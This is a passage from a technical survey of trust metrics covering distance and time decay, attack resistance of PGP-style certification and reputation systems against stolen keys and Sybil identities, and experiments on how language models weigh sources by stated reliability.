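A depth limit is easy to understand, but it cuts trust off abruptly. MoleTrust, a method for recommending products, works outwards from the user through the people they trust and stops at a set depth, called the horizon. Victor, De Cock and Cornelis note in *Trust and Recommendations* that where users can only mark others as trusted or not, MoleTrust bases the level of trust in a person on their distance from the horizon.

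Multiplying by a constant factor at each step fits the formula better. Appleseed, by Ziegler and Lausen, does this by treating trust as energy that the user releases into the network. Each person keeps part of the energy and passes the rest to the people they trust. With a factor of 0.85, someone who receives 100 units keeps 15 and passes on 85.

Such a factor makes sense when every link is simply marked "trusted", because otherwise a long chain would count as much as a short one. It is harder to justify when the links already have strengths and the method multiplies them, because the factor then reduces trust a second time for the same doubt.

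Multiplication is one of several ways to combine the strengths of links. In an example from Victor and colleagues, a trusts b at 0.5 and b trusts c at 0.7. Multiplying gives 0.35, taking the weakest link gives 0.5, and subtracting the combined doubts (0.5 and 0.3) from 1 gives 0.2. If the strengths are probabilities, multiplying gives the chance that both links are sound when they fail independently. Taking the weakest link gives that chance when their failures coincide as much as possible, and subtracting the doubts gives it when their failures never coincide. For five links of 0.9, the three methods give 0.59, 0.9 and 0.5, so how the failures are related matters more than the exact strength of any link.

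TidalTrust avoids the problem by dropping long and weak chains. Jennifer Golbeck designed it for social networks in which people rate one another from 1 to 10. Katz and Golbeck (2006), in *Prioritized Default Logic with Trust Values*, describe how it works:

1. Search outwards from the user until the search reaches the person in question, and keep only chains of that shortest length.
2. Score each chain by its lowest rating, and use the best chain's score as a threshold.
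3. Work back towards the user. At each step, average the ratings that come from contacts rated at or above the threshold, giving more weight to higher-rated contacts.

Suppose Alice rates Bob 9, Carol 9 and Dave 6, and they rate Erin 10, 6 and 2 respectively. The threshold is 9, so TidalTrust ignores Dave and gives Erin an 8. A weighted average of all three opinions would be 6.5. Ignoring low-rated sources can discard the only warning, as can deleting uncertain chains in subjective logic. TidalTrust uses distance only to decide which chains count and doesn't shrink the result with distance, so a chain of 10s gives a 10 however long it is.

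### Accuracy at different distances

Golbeck chose these rules after measuring how errors grow with distance. She took pairs of people where one had rated the other directly, ignored that rating, and looked for other chains between them. The table shows the lowest average error for chains of each length, on the ten-point scale.

| Lowest rating in the chain | 2 links | 3 links | 4 links | 5 links |
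|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 1.52 | 1.92 | 2.44 |
| 8 | 1.25 | 1.70 | 2.05 | 2.52 |
| 6 | 1.70 | 2.08 | 2.37 | 2.92 |

Adding a third link reduces accuracy about as much as lowering the lowest rating from 8 to 6. But Golbeck partly calculated the errors by combining the ratings along each chain with the usual error for such ratings, so some of the increase in error may come from the method.

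In a separate test on the film site FilmTrust, TidalTrust was off by 1.35 points on average, while a simple average was off by 1.93. If the two tests are comparable, even the best four-link chains do no better than the simple average.

Massa and Avesani (2007), in *Trust-aware Recommender Systems*, used MoleTrust to predict 1-to-5 product ratings on Epinions. They hid 664,824 ratings one at a time and estimated each from the ratings of people within one, two or three links. In the table, new users have fewer than five ratings, and disputed products have widely varying ratings.

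| Whose ratings count | Average number of people | Ratings it could predict | Error, all ratings | Error, new users | Error, disputed products |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Within 1 link | 10 | 28% | 0.832 | 0.674 | 1.425 |
| Within 2 links | 400 | 60% | 0.846 | 0.833 | 1.618 |
| Within 3 links | 4,386 | 74% | 0.829 | 0.854 | 1.687 |
| Everyone | all | 88% | 0.821 | 0.856 | 1.741 |

Massa and Avesani conclude that more distant people are worse predictors. Their figures support this for new users and disputed products, but not over all ratings, where a plain average of everyone's opinions did best. Nearly half the ratings were 5s, so most products had little disagreement that trust could help resolve. Golbeck's doctoral thesis, *Computing and Applying Trust in Web-based Social Networks* (2005), reports a similar result for FilmTrust, where predictions based on trust beat several common methods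 for users whose opinion of a film differed from the average.

Each row also covers a different set of ratings. Predictions based on direct contacts covered only 11% of new users' ratings, compared with 42% for predictions based on people within three links. The extra ratings may have been harder to predict at any distance, so the jump from 0.674 to 0.854 probably overstates the effect of distance. A fair test would compare all three horizons on the same ratings.

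In *Trust and Distrust Aggregation Enhanced with Path Length Incorporation* (2012), Verbiest, Cornelis and colleagues found a smaller effect on CouchSurfing, where travellers look for free places to stay. They hid 10,000 trust ratings and tried to predict them. Allowing three links instead of two raised the share they could predict from 57% to 67%. With the best of their basic rules, the average error rose only from 0.289 to 0.294, out of a possible 2.

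They improved on this by using three-link chains only where no two-link chain existed. The best version also used longer chains when there was only one short chain, because relying on a single chain led to large errors more often. However, Hee Seok Song tested two real social networks and found that errors grew with distance but did not shrink as the number of chains increased.

None of these experiments tested whether a distant source is more likely to be wrong about a fact.

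### Expiry dates and revocation

An expiry date limits trust by time, as a depth limit does by distance. Evidence has full weight until that date and none afterwards. Revocation withdraws trust immediately, but only for people who receive the notice, so an expiry date limits the damage when the notice doesn't arrive. If a thief steals a key on a random day of its one-year life and nobody learns of the revocation, the key stays usable for another six months on average. With a 90-day life, the average falls to 45 days, but the key must be renewed more often.

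Revoking a key can also cast doubt on its earlier signatures. OpenPGP lets the owner state a reason for the revocation. Signatures from a retired key remain good, but if the key was stolen, all its signatures are suspect, because the thief can backdate new ones. Reducing trust gradually over time doesn't account for this distinction, which also applies to other sources. A newspaper's old articles are no less reliable because it has closed, but if a reporter invented some interviews, readers should reconsider all of that reporter's work.

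### Forgetting factors

The Beta reputation system makes old ratings fade gradually. In each period, it multiplies the stored counts of good and bad outcomes by a forgetting factor, λ, and then adds the new ones. With a λ of 1 it forgets nothing, and with a λ of 0 it remembers only the latest period. A source with one outcome per period ends up with a total count of

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ)

A λ of 0.9 keeps at most ten periods' worth of evidence, and a λ of 0.99 keeps at most a hundred, however long the source has been active. This also limits the score. With a λ of 0.9, the maximum is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or about 0.92, even after a hundred years of perfect monthly results.

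A period can be a day or a single transaction. If evidence fades by the day, a source gradually loses its record when it is inactive. An inactive source keeps its record if evidence fades by the transaction, but a busy one can then reduce the weight of a fraud by making many small honest sales. With a λ of 0.9, 22 further sales reduce that weight to about a tenth of its original value.

### Fading to zero or to ignorance

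If Alice hasn't visited a garage for years, she becomes less sure how good it is, but the passing time doesn't show that it has become bad. Multiplying a trust score by a factor treats this uncertainty as distrust, so a good source that falls silent eventually gets the same score as a proven liar. Applying the factor to the evidence instead of the score avoids this. In subjective logic, belief and disbelief both shrink, uncertainty grows, and the expected value returns to the base rate.

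*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system for AI agents that share a memory. Each agent has a separate trust score for each subject area, which starts at 0.5 and then depends on how many of the agent's claims have passed outside checks. The system applies decay towards ignorance directly to this score. Without new results, the score moves halfway back to 0.5 every 30 days.

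The table compares this with other kinds of fading for four sources that all start at 0.9, with a half-life of 30 days in each case.

| Days without news | Score fades to zero | Score fades to 0.5 | Evidence fades, from 8 good and 0 bad | Evidence fades, from 80 good and 8 bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 30 | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| 60 | 0.23 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
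| 90 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

When evidence fades, a source with a long record stays trusted longer than one with a short record. Human trust may work similarly. In a model that Song and Barber describe, strong ties can withstand bad experiences, moderate ties weaken when contact stops, and weak ties may end. The shared-memory system's main formula doesn't include the length of the record, so trust in an agent with nine correct claims out of ten fades as fast as trust in one with 900 out of 1,000.

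Fading to ignorance also raises low scores. An agent with a score of 0.1 rises to 0.3 after 30 days and 0.4 after 60 without doing anything to earn it. That may be fair to an agent whose software has since improved, but it also lets a deliberate liar raise its score by waiting. Keeping bad evidence for longer than good evidence would make waiting less useful, but would also punish honest mistakes for longer.

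The claims in the shared memory age separately from the agents' trust scores. When two claims conflict, the system averages three numbers for each: how recent it is, how strong its evidence is and how far the system trusts the agent. The claim with the higher average wins, but the system keeps both if their averages are within 0.05 of each other. The recency score has a default half-life of 24 hours, so recency can easily outweigh a good record. Suppose an agent with a perfect record stored a claim two days ago, and an untested agent now contradicts it with equally strong evidence. The older claim scores 0.25 for recency and about 1 for trust, while the new one scores 1 and 0.5, so the new claim wins by about 0.08. Favoring the newer claim makes sense for the number of items in a warehouse but not for a person's birthplace, so the half-life should depend on how quickly the fact can change.

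Jlassi and colleagues ran the full system on 3,456 artificial cases. It reached a decision in 58% of them, and in 12.7% of those decisions it chose a wrong claim when the right one was available. When they fixed every agent's trust at 0.5, as if all the records had faded completely, the system decided only 33% of the cases and made this mistake in 15.5% of its decisions. Records are therefore worth keeping, but the researchers didn't vary the 30-day half-life, so the tests don't show how long to keep them.

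### Choosing the rate

Many of the constants in use are conventions, including GnuPG's depth limit of five. Shaw (2005), in *disjunct paths*, called that limit "a more or less sane default" and added that it seldom affects the result, because few people know everyone along such a long chain. The 30-day half-life also seems to be a convention. *Enabling Regulatory Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives recent behaviour more weight in its reputation scores for AI agents but doesn't state a rate. Its experiments measure how well the system detects attacks and how fast it runs.

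Fewer researchers have fitted the constant to data. Guha and colleagues compared factors of 0.5 and 0.9 on the Epinions data. Verbiest and colleagues divided each chain's weight by a power of its length. For a simple weighted average, a power of about 10 gave the best results. A two-link chain then counts (3/2)¹⁰, or about 58, times as much as a three-link chain, which is close to using only the shortest chains. They chose that power using the same ratings they were predicting, and it may not suit another network. Katz and Golbeck expect shorter chains to be better everywhere, but warn that the size of the advantage will vary.

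The right rate of time decay depends on how often sources change. The table compares two forgetting factors for a source with one transaction per period and a long record.

| | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Most evidence remembered | 10 transactions | 100 transactions |
| Half-life | 7 transactions | 69 transactions |
| A perfect source turns bad: failures before its score drops below 0.5 | 7 | 69 |
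| A source is always 90% reliable: share of the time its score is below 0.8 | about a quarter | almost none |

If trust decays slowly, a source that has turned bad keeps a high score for too long, because its old successes outweigh its new failures. Without any decay, a source with 1,000 successes could fail 1,000 times before its score fell below 0.5. Fast decay reveals the change sooner, but it discounts so much of a good record that ordinary bad luck looks like a decline. With fast decay, a buyer who required a score of 0.8 would repeatedly reject a source that was reliable 90% of the time.

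If a source's reliability drifts gradually, the best memory length is roughly the standard deviation of a single outcome divided by the typical drift per transaction. For a source that succeeds 90% of the time, the standard deviation is 0.3. If its reliability drifts by about 0.01 per transaction, Alice should remember about 30 transactions, which means a λ of about 0.97. She would need past data to estimate the drift, and the calculation doesn't cover a source that changes suddenly or on purpose.

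No forgetting factor would have exposed the XZ attacker, whose record was good and recent. For sources whose behavior changes visibly, Alice can keep two scores, one that discounts old evidence quickly and one that discounts it slowly. If the first falls well below the second, she has a reason to check the source before deciding whether to discard its record.

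## How much damage can false endorsements do?

Rules that weaken trust with distance and time work well against honest mistakes and gradual change. Attackers are harder to deal with because they choose whom to deceive and can invent fake people to back up a lie. No rule stops every attack, so researchers ask how much an attacker can gain for a given amount of effort.

### Stolen keys and deceived owners

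*Attack-resistant trust metrics for public key certification* (Levien and Aiken, 1998) represents signed keys as a graph. Each key is a point, and so is each claim that a key belongs to a certain name. An arrow from one key to another means the first key's owner accepts the second as an introducer. An arrow from a key to a claim means the key's owner vouches for the claim. The attacker wants users to accept a forgery, a false claim about who owns a key.

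In a node attack, the attacker steals a secret key and can sign anything with it. In an edge attack, the attacker only tricks the owner into accepting a false key as an introducer. *Attack Resistant Trust Metrics*, Levien's draft thesis (2004), gives the example of a forged email in which a "friend" asks for a signature. Deceiving an owner is easier than stealing a key, but it achieves less. The attacker can use a stolen key to sign a forged key directly, but a deceived owner vouches only for the false introducer, whose key the attacker must then use to sign the forged one.

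Levien and Aiken also assume the attacker can create any number of new keys and stop genuine signatures from reaching users. The keyserver flooding of 2019 had much the same effect as blocking signatures, because it left GnuPG unable to import the flooded keys.

Levien and Aiken compare only rules that accept nearly all genuine keys, such as 95% or 99% of them, because a user could otherwise block every forgery by accepting no keys.

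### Why a few stolen keys are always enough

Suppose that d people have certified each key. An attacker who can choose which keys to steal then proceeds as follows:

1. Find a genuine key that most users accept, such as Jack's. There must be one, since every user accepts nearly all genuine keys.
2. Steal the secret keys of the d people who certified it.
3. Block their signatures on Jack's real key, and use the stolen keys to sign a false key in Jack's name.

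The graph now has the same shape as before, with the forgery in place of Jack's real key. Any rule that uses only the pattern of endorsements therefore gives the forgery the score that Jack's key had, and everyone who would have accepted Jack's key accepts the forgery. A rule can avoid this only by using information from outside the graph. Trust on first use checks keys against stored copies, so it warns anyone who has already stored Jack's real key.

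An attacker who can only deceive owners can replace Jack's d certifiers with d false keys, but each false key needs endorsements from the d people who had endorsed the certifier it replaces. The attacker must therefore deceive d² people, or fewer if the certifiers share endorsers. Levien and Aiken write this number as αd² and expect α to lie between 0.5 and 1 in practice. With ten certifiers per key and an α of 0.5, the attacker must either steal 10 keys or deceive 50 owners.

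### Which rules come close to the limit

Levien and Aiken compared five rules with this theoretical best. One, a simplified version of Maurer's rule, works like the probabilistic method for GnuPG but assigns probabilities to links instead of introducers. Another, by Reiter and Stubblebine, counts chains of limited length that share no intermediate keys.

| Rule | Keys to steal | Owners to deceive | False endorsements needed |
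|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest chain | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Maurer | 1 | 1 | d |
| Reiter and Stubblebine | d | d | d |
| Maximum flow | d | d | d |
| Maximum flow, tuned against deception | d | αd² | αd² |
| Best possible | d | αd² | αd² |

Maurer's rule fails because chains with no links in common may still pass through the same key, so a thief needs to steal only that key. Reiter and Stubblebine's rule avoids this, but Levien and Aiken think its limit on chain length does harm. The limit excludes some genuine chains, so users who want to accept as many genuine keys as before have to require fewer chains, and fewer chains are easier to fake. This is a good argument against length limits for someone who wants to accept almost everybody, but a weaker one for someone who wants to accept only a few people.

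Sequoia's version of maximum flow limits how much trust each signature can carry. Levien and Aiken instead limit how much each key can carry, so a thief gains nothing by making more signatures with a stolen key. If every key has ten certifiers and each certifier can carry a tenth of the trust that a user requires, nine stolen keys can supply only nine tenths of it.

Users who have endorsed very few people pose a problem. Suppose Alice has endorsed two keys, while every other key has three certifiers. If each key could carry a third of the required trust, only two thirds could pass through the two keys Alice endorsed, and she would reject everyone further away. Raising every key's capacity to a half would fix that, but then a thief could forge almost any genuine key by stealing two others. Levien and Aiken raise the capacity only near the user. A thief with two keys then succeeds against Alice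 only if they are the two she endorsed herself, and those are of little use against anyone else. In a network of 10,000 keys with ten certifiers each, nine stolen keys can fool at most 9 × 10/10,000 of the users, or 0.9%.

The tuned version also allows more capacity next to the key in question and much less elsewhere. With the figures above, each deceived owner in between can contribute only a fiftieth of what the user requires.

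This protection depends on people collecting many signatures, which many PGP users did not do. In the late 1990s, about 35% of the keys in the well-connected part of the network had only one signer. Users had to either reject those keys or accept that a thief with one stolen key could forge any of them.

A thief can also reuse the same keys, so Twigg and Dimmock, in *Attack-Resistance of Computational Trust Models*, measure the average effort per forgery. They prove that it never rises, and may fall, as the attacker adds forgeries. They also find that elaborate formulas add little protection. With one stolen key, a thief can push scores computed with Beth and colleagues' method or Jøsang's subjective logic close to any value.

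In subjective logic, the damage depends on whether trust in the stolen key's owner is counted more than once. Suppose Alice trusts the owner at (0.8, 0, 0.2), and the thief invents ten introducers who are all practically certain that a forged key is genuine. Her belief that the key is genuine reaches 0.98 if she discounts each report separately before fusing them, but only 0.8 if she fuses them first, though even that may be enough for her to accept the key.

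### Advogato

If users judge each key separately, nothing limits the total number of forgeries. Levien proposed judging all the members of a network together. He tried this on Advogato, a website for programmers that he launched in November 1999. Members certified one another, and a program used the certificates to decide who could post articles.

The program gives each member a capacity that falls with distance from the trust root. According to *A comparison of two trust metrics* (Ruderman, 2004), the root had a capacity of 800, members one or two steps away had 200, and those three steps away had 50. Trust then flows outwards along the certificates. Each member it reaches keeps one unit and can pass on the rest, up to their capacity. The program accepts everyone who keeps a unit.

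This limits how many false members can get in. Trust can reach them only through honest members who certified one of them by mistake. Levien calls these honest members "confused". A confused member with capacity c keeps one unit and passes on at most c − 1, and each false member uses up one unit. Three confused members with a capacity of 50 each can therefore let in at most 3 × 49 = 147 false members, even if the attacker creates a million accounts. A rule that accepted everyone within five steps of the root would let in all million accounts if even one confused member was close enough to the root.

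The drawback of a fixed supply of trust is that a new certificate can divert trust from an accepted member, who then loses that status. The total number of accepted members never falls, however.

After about 18 months, the site had more than 1,000 active members and very little spam. Levien calls this "strong anecdotal evidence" for the method, but he didn't compare the site with a similar one that lacked the method, and a small site for programmers may not have attracted many attackers.

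Members did make mistakes. Someone registered as "rms", the initials used by the free-software leader Richard Stallman, and 288 members certified the account at the highest level, Master. That put the impostor in fourth place on the site. One member admitted being fairly sure the account was fake, but thought the real Stallman deserved the credit. Levien's limit applies to the number of false accounts, but one convincing impostor might do more harm than a hundred spammers.

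### Does Advogato's limit hold?

Ruderman found a gap in the proof. A member's capacity depends on their distance from the root, which an attacker can change. In his example, capacities fall from 400 to 100, 25, 8, 2 and 1 with each further step. The attacker confuses one member with a capacity of 400 and 400 members with a capacity of 1. At those capacities, the confused members could let in at most 399 false members, since someone with a capacity of 1 has nothing to pass on. But if the attacker can persuade the member with a capacity of 400 to certify the other 400, those 400 move closer to the root and their capacities rise.

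Matt Brubeck replied in a comment on Ruderman's blog post *The Advogato trust metric is not attack-resistant* that this goes beyond what the attacker may be able to do. Attackers can make their own accounts look trustworthy because they control how those accounts behave, but they don't control how other members come across. Brubeck argued that the proof is sound if confused members certify only false accounts.

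Ruderman answered, and Brubeck agreed, that the attacker needs just one more step. The well-placed member certifies a false account, which then certifies the 400 others. Those 400 accounts are two steps from the well-placed member and have a capacity of 25 each, which raises the limit to 400 × 24 + 399 = 9,999.

The original guarantee therefore fails, but the attacker is unlikely to get close to 9,999 accounts. Capacity only limits how much trust an account can receive, and that trust still has to come from the root. At most 399 units can arrive through the well-placed member. The rest would have to come from honest members who had certified the other 400, and each of those members could pass on at most one unit before the attack.

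Ruderman also questions whether capacity is a fair measure of an attacker's effort, since a member with four times the capacity may be no harder to fool. He prefers PageRank with random jumps only to trusted pages. With the usual damping, this limits the false pages' combined score to about 5.7 times the deceived pages' combined score before the attack.

### False identities

Creating many false identities to gain influence in a network is called a Sybil attack. Douceur, in *The Sybil Attack*, argues that large systems without a central authority can't prevent it in practice. If q existing members must vouch for each newcomer, q conspirators can admit any number of false members. Douceur applies this to PGP, where it is partly right. With GnuPG's default settings, three conspirators whom Alice trusts marginally can get her software to accept any number of false keys, but the invented owners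 can't vouch for anyone until Alice assigns them trust herself.

Scoring rules have a deeper problem if they are symmetric, meaning that they depend only on the pattern of endorsements, so swapping two members' names would swap their scores. Ruderman describes an attack on such rules in which the attacker invents a double for every real member and copies all the endorsements among them. The most respected member's double then has the same score as the original, because nothing in the pattern shows which half of the network is real.

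Cheng and Friedman showed in 2005 that, in general, no symmetric rule can be proof against Sybil attacks, according to *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021). An attacker doesn't need to copy the whole network. Every symmetric rule has cases in which a member can climb the ranking by adding a single false identity, according to the lecture slides *Network Economics* (Loiseau, 2016).

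A trust root breaks the symmetry because an attacker can copy the root but can't make Alice start from the copy. If Alice scores each person by the maximum flow from her own key to theirs, false identities can't raise an attacker's score, because any flow that reaches them has to pass through the attacker or someone else who endorsed them.

Stannat and colleagues state that maximum flow protects rankings as well as scores, but Loiseau disagrees. Loiseau is right if members can also withdraw endorsements. Suppose Alice gives Bob 5 units of trust and Dave 1, and both pass all of it on to Carol. Carol scores 6 and Bob scores 5. If Bob withdraws his endorsement of Carol, her score falls to 1 and he overtakes her. Loiseau lists PathRank, which scores people by their shortest chain from the root, as protecting both scores and rankings. But in Levien and Aiken's table, the shortest-chain rule is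 the easiest to defeat. A single careless endorsement from someone near the root can bring an attacker closer to it, even though creating false identities can't.

An attacker may benefit from creating many false identities even when none of them outscores the attacker. Stannat and colleagues study networks whose members do work for one another, such as sharing files, and help those with good scores. If an attacker has a maximum flow of 5, each of 100 false identities behind the attacker can also score 5, and all of them can ask for help. Advogato avoids this by calculating one flow for everybody, so the false identities have to share the flow that reaches them.

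Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse (2022), in *MeritRank*, conjecture that no reputation system can be generalizable, work without trusted parties and resist Sybil attacks at once. *A Survey of Recent Advancements in Secure Peer-to-Peer Networks* (2025) still attributes the weakness of peer-to-peer networks to their lack of admission control and of any trusted authority.

### The price of cheap names

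An attacker with only one identity at a time can still misbehave, drop the name and return as a newcomer. Friedman and Resnick (2001) calculate how much this harms everyone else in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*. In their model, players meet in random pairs and can see each other's records. If both cooperate, each earns 1. If only one cheats, the cheater earns 2 and the partner loses 1. If both cheat, neither earns anything. In each round, some players leave and newcomers replace them.

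If names are permanent, players can punish cheats in the next round, and nearly everyone cooperates. A cheat who can change names at will escapes punishment by returning as a newcomer. The players could threaten to stop cooperating altogether after any offence, but then one malicious player or one mistake would end cooperation for everyone.

A sturdier solution is to let established players cheat newcomers some of the time. Cheating earns one extra point, so a player who starts again as a newcomer has to lose at least that much. Honest newcomers suffer too, because nobody can tell them from returning cheats. When a tenth of the players leave each round, established players have to cheat about 58% of the newcomers they meet, and the average payoff per round falls from 1 to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people sometimes make mistakes, no stable arrangement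 does noticeably better.

Real communities also put newcomers at a disadvantage. Friedman and Resnick mention eBay sellers who waited for a newcomer's cheque to clear before sending goods but sent them to established buyers at once, and traders of *Magic* cards who expected the person without a reputation to send their cards first.

An entry fee would also discourage people from changing names, so newcomers could be treated well. But a fee high enough to deter a rich cheat may keep out poorer honest people. Tests of computing power have the same weakness. Douceur shows that someone with a thousand times the resources of the weakest honest member can pass as a thousand members, or as any number if the system doesn't test them all at once. Researchers who still propose such tests aim "to discourage rather than prevent" attacks, according to *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*.

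Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person a single pseudonym in each community. An intermediary checks who is applying and signs the pseudonym without seeing it, using a cryptographic method called a blind signature. Members stay anonymous but can't escape a bad record by taking a new name, so newcomers no longer have to accept poor treatment until they earn trust. The Linux Foundation's planned credentials, limited to one per person, use much the same idea.

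### What roots and costly identities each buy

With a good root, an attacker's gains depend on how many real members they deceive, and inventing more identities helps little or not at all. The drawbacks are that somebody has to choose the root well, and that honest people may be left out if nobody near the root knows them.

Charging for identities limits the damage without needing a root, but an attacker with enough money can still buy influence. Ruderman describes a version of PageRank that gives every registered domain an equal share of the random jumps. If there were a million domains, an attacker could buy 100,000 more at about $10 each, spending $1 million to receive 9% of the jumps. That would stop a casual spammer but not a government or a large company. Charging for identities also makes punishment effective, which a root can't do by itself, because a cheat who loses a name has to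 pay for another.

A pseudonym that each person can get only once provides both kinds of protection, but everyone must trust the intermediary that issues it as a root. An attacker must then corrupt the intermediary, recruit real people, or earn genuine trust under a single name, as the XZ attacker did.

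## Do language models weigh sources by reliability?

A language model that answers a question from several documents has to discount and fuse them somehow, although its code contains no explicit rule for doing so. Researchers can estimate how much weight the model gives each source by keeping the claims fixed, changing who makes them, and measuring how much the answer changes. They can then compare that change with the one a formal rule would produce.

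In experiments published in 2026, most of the larger models could name the better of two sources when the prompt contained both sources' records. How much this affected their answers ranged from not at all to completely, sometimes for the same model on different tasks.

### Which sources models favour

*Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) tested how 13 open-weight models handle conflicts between sources. Each prompt contained two tables about a fictional person, building or product. The tables differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, and each was attributed to a source with a made-up name. The study compared the probability of each answer with and without the source names. For example, if a model gives an answer 50% when the tables are anonymous, and 60% when a government agency supports it and a social media user supports the alternative, the model's preference for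 the agency is 10 points.

Eleven of the 13 models preferred both government agencies and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. All of them tended to favour newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Since the sources had no history, these preferences can't be right or wrong. In 38 of 195 comparisons, a model's answer to a direct question about which source was more credible was the opposite of the preference it had shown in practice.

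*Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues, 2026) introduces Learn2Discern, a test that uses 132 real news sites with known reliability scores. When the researchers asked models to rate the sites, the ratings matched those scores only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.41.

The task is much easier when the prompt contains each source's record. In one test from *What Counts as Evidence?* (Zhang, Jiang and Lu, 2026), the prompt described one source that had been right in seven of its last eight reports and another that had been right in four. The largest models named the better source at least 98% of the time, while models with 8 to 14 billion parameters did so between 49% and 87% of the time.

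### Whether reliability affects the answer

Learn2Discern asks a model a question with a numerical answer, such as the percentage of Americans who held some view in 1973. It then tells the model that a named news site gives another figure, and asks again. The site's figure may be correct, or a third, half, twice or three times the true value. Ashkinaze and colleagues ran nearly 670,000 of these trials on 13 models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.

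The models revised their answers only slightly more for more reliable sites. The correlation between the size of the revision and the site's reliability was between 0.02 and 0.06. When two sites made the same claim, models revised their answers more for the more reliable one only 51% or 52% of the time. A site's popularity mattered about twice as much as its reliability, but its correlation was still only 0.07. Larger and newer models were better at resisting false figures and accepting true ones, but no better at weighing sites by reliability.

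A model can fail this test because it misjudges the sites or because it doesn't use its judgement. To separate these failures, the researchers had models rate each site before revising their answers. The revisions correlated at 0.46 with the models' own ratings but only 0.09 with the actual reliability scores. Even a model that followed its own ratings perfectly would reach a correlation of only about 0.41 with the actual scores, so both failures need fixing. The 0.46 probably overstates how much models normally use their judgement, because asking for a rating first made them more likely to use it.

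Zhang and colleagues tested the same gap with track records in the prompt. In their 500 fictional scenarios, two sources contradict each other, for example about where an object is. The researchers swapped their track records, changed nothing else, and counted how often the model's choice followed the better one.

The Beta formula gives the two sources reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, so if nothing else favours either answer, the better source is right with probability 0.8. A model that must pick one answer should therefore always pick that source's, and swapping the sources' records should change how often it picks a given answer by 100 percentage points. The table also shows how much the choice depended on the order of the reports, which should not matter.

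| Model | Names the better source | Effect of swapping records (points) | Effect of text order (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.2% | 0.7 | 43.7 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 | 8.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 6.3 | 13.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 | 2.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 100% | 73.0 | 5.7 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 100% | 88.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 100% | 100.0 | 0.2 |

Newer models are not always better at using the records. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Sol, but Qwen3.8-27B used the records no more than Qwen3.5-27B did.

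The task matters at least as much. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) describes a fictional village where two people forecast the level of a river. According to a log, one was right in 18 of 20 weeks and the other in 10. Six models rated how likely a new forecast was to be true, on a scale from 0 to 100, and they rated the better forecaster's claims 15.5 to 41.1 points higher. Some of the models came close to the 36-point difference that the Beta formula gives for a forecast with an even chance of being right.

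Qwen3.5-27B had the highest figure, even though it almost ignored records in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios. GPT-5 also used the river log, though it barely distinguished between news sites in Learn2Discern. The models probably used the log because it was prominent and concerned exactly the kind of claim they had to judge. In Learn2Discern, a model had only a site's name to go on, and in Zhang and colleagues' scenarios it had to weigh the record against details about timing, evidence and who had told whom.

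Guan also tested how much a good forecasting record increased trust on other subjects. Five of the six models gave the better forecaster more credit for natural explanations of village events, such as blaming a fever on goat pens, but hardly any more for explanations involving spirits. Guan treats this as a sharp boundary between two domains of knowledge. But under Jøsang's rule that trust should be limited to its purpose, the extra credit for natural explanations is odder than the near absence of it for spirits, because forecasting a river doesn't show that someone understands fevers.

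### Stated accuracy and later evidence

A source's reliability should also affect how easily new evidence overturns its claims. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with coin tosses. Each prompt gives a source's estimate of how often a coin lands heads, and states that checks found the source's earlier reports accurate 95% of the time or, in other prompts, 55%. The model makes its own estimate, sees 16 tosses and then estimates again.

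Suppose the source says the coin lands heads 75% of the time. An ideal listener who considers the source either right or uninformative would first estimate the probability of heads at 0.74 if the source's accuracy is 95%, and at 0.64 if it is 55%. If only four of the 16 tosses are heads, both estimates should fall to about 0.28, because the tosses are strong evidence against the source's claim even when its accuracy is 95%.

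Of the six models tested this way, which had 8 to 32 billion parameters, only Qwen3-32B both discounted the weaker source at the start and later gave up that source's claim more readily. It initially gave the weaker source 82% of full weight and the stronger one 99%. After the tosses, it retained 45% of what it had taken from the weaker source and 83% of what it had taken from the stronger one. These differences are in the right direction, but the ideal listener would have started at 55% and 95%, so the model still gave the weaker source far too much weight.

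None of the others did all of this. Gemma-3-12B discounted the weaker source but didn't drop its claim, while Qwen3-8B dropped the claim but didn't discount the source. Llama-3.1-8B did neither. Qwen3.8-27B started with weights of 74% and 88%, then kept about 30% of either claim. All these results come from asking for the expected number of heads in 100 tosses. When the researchers instead asked for the chance of heads on the next toss, Llama-3.1-8B began to revise the claims, but it kept about 40% of each, regardless of the source's accuracy. The stated accuracy usually had some effect, but a user couldn't predict what it would be.

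### Convincing methods and impossible numbers

Models often have no record to consult and must judge a source by what it presents. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, wrote workplace message threads in which four sources give different estimates of a quantity, such as the share of customers a company keeps. They measured the influence of one source with the Source Preference Index:

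SPI = (model's estimate − average of the other sources)/(chosen source's estimate − average of the other sources)

An SPI of 0 means the model's figure matches the other sources, and 1 means it matches the chosen source. In one thread, the other sources averaged about 82% and an analyst claimed 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave final figures of 52% to 55%, for an SPI between 0.82 and 0.91.

In its reasoning, the model had rightly called the analyst's figures suspicious. The analyst reported a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, but with this experiment's sample of 2,400 customers, it should be more than three points wide.

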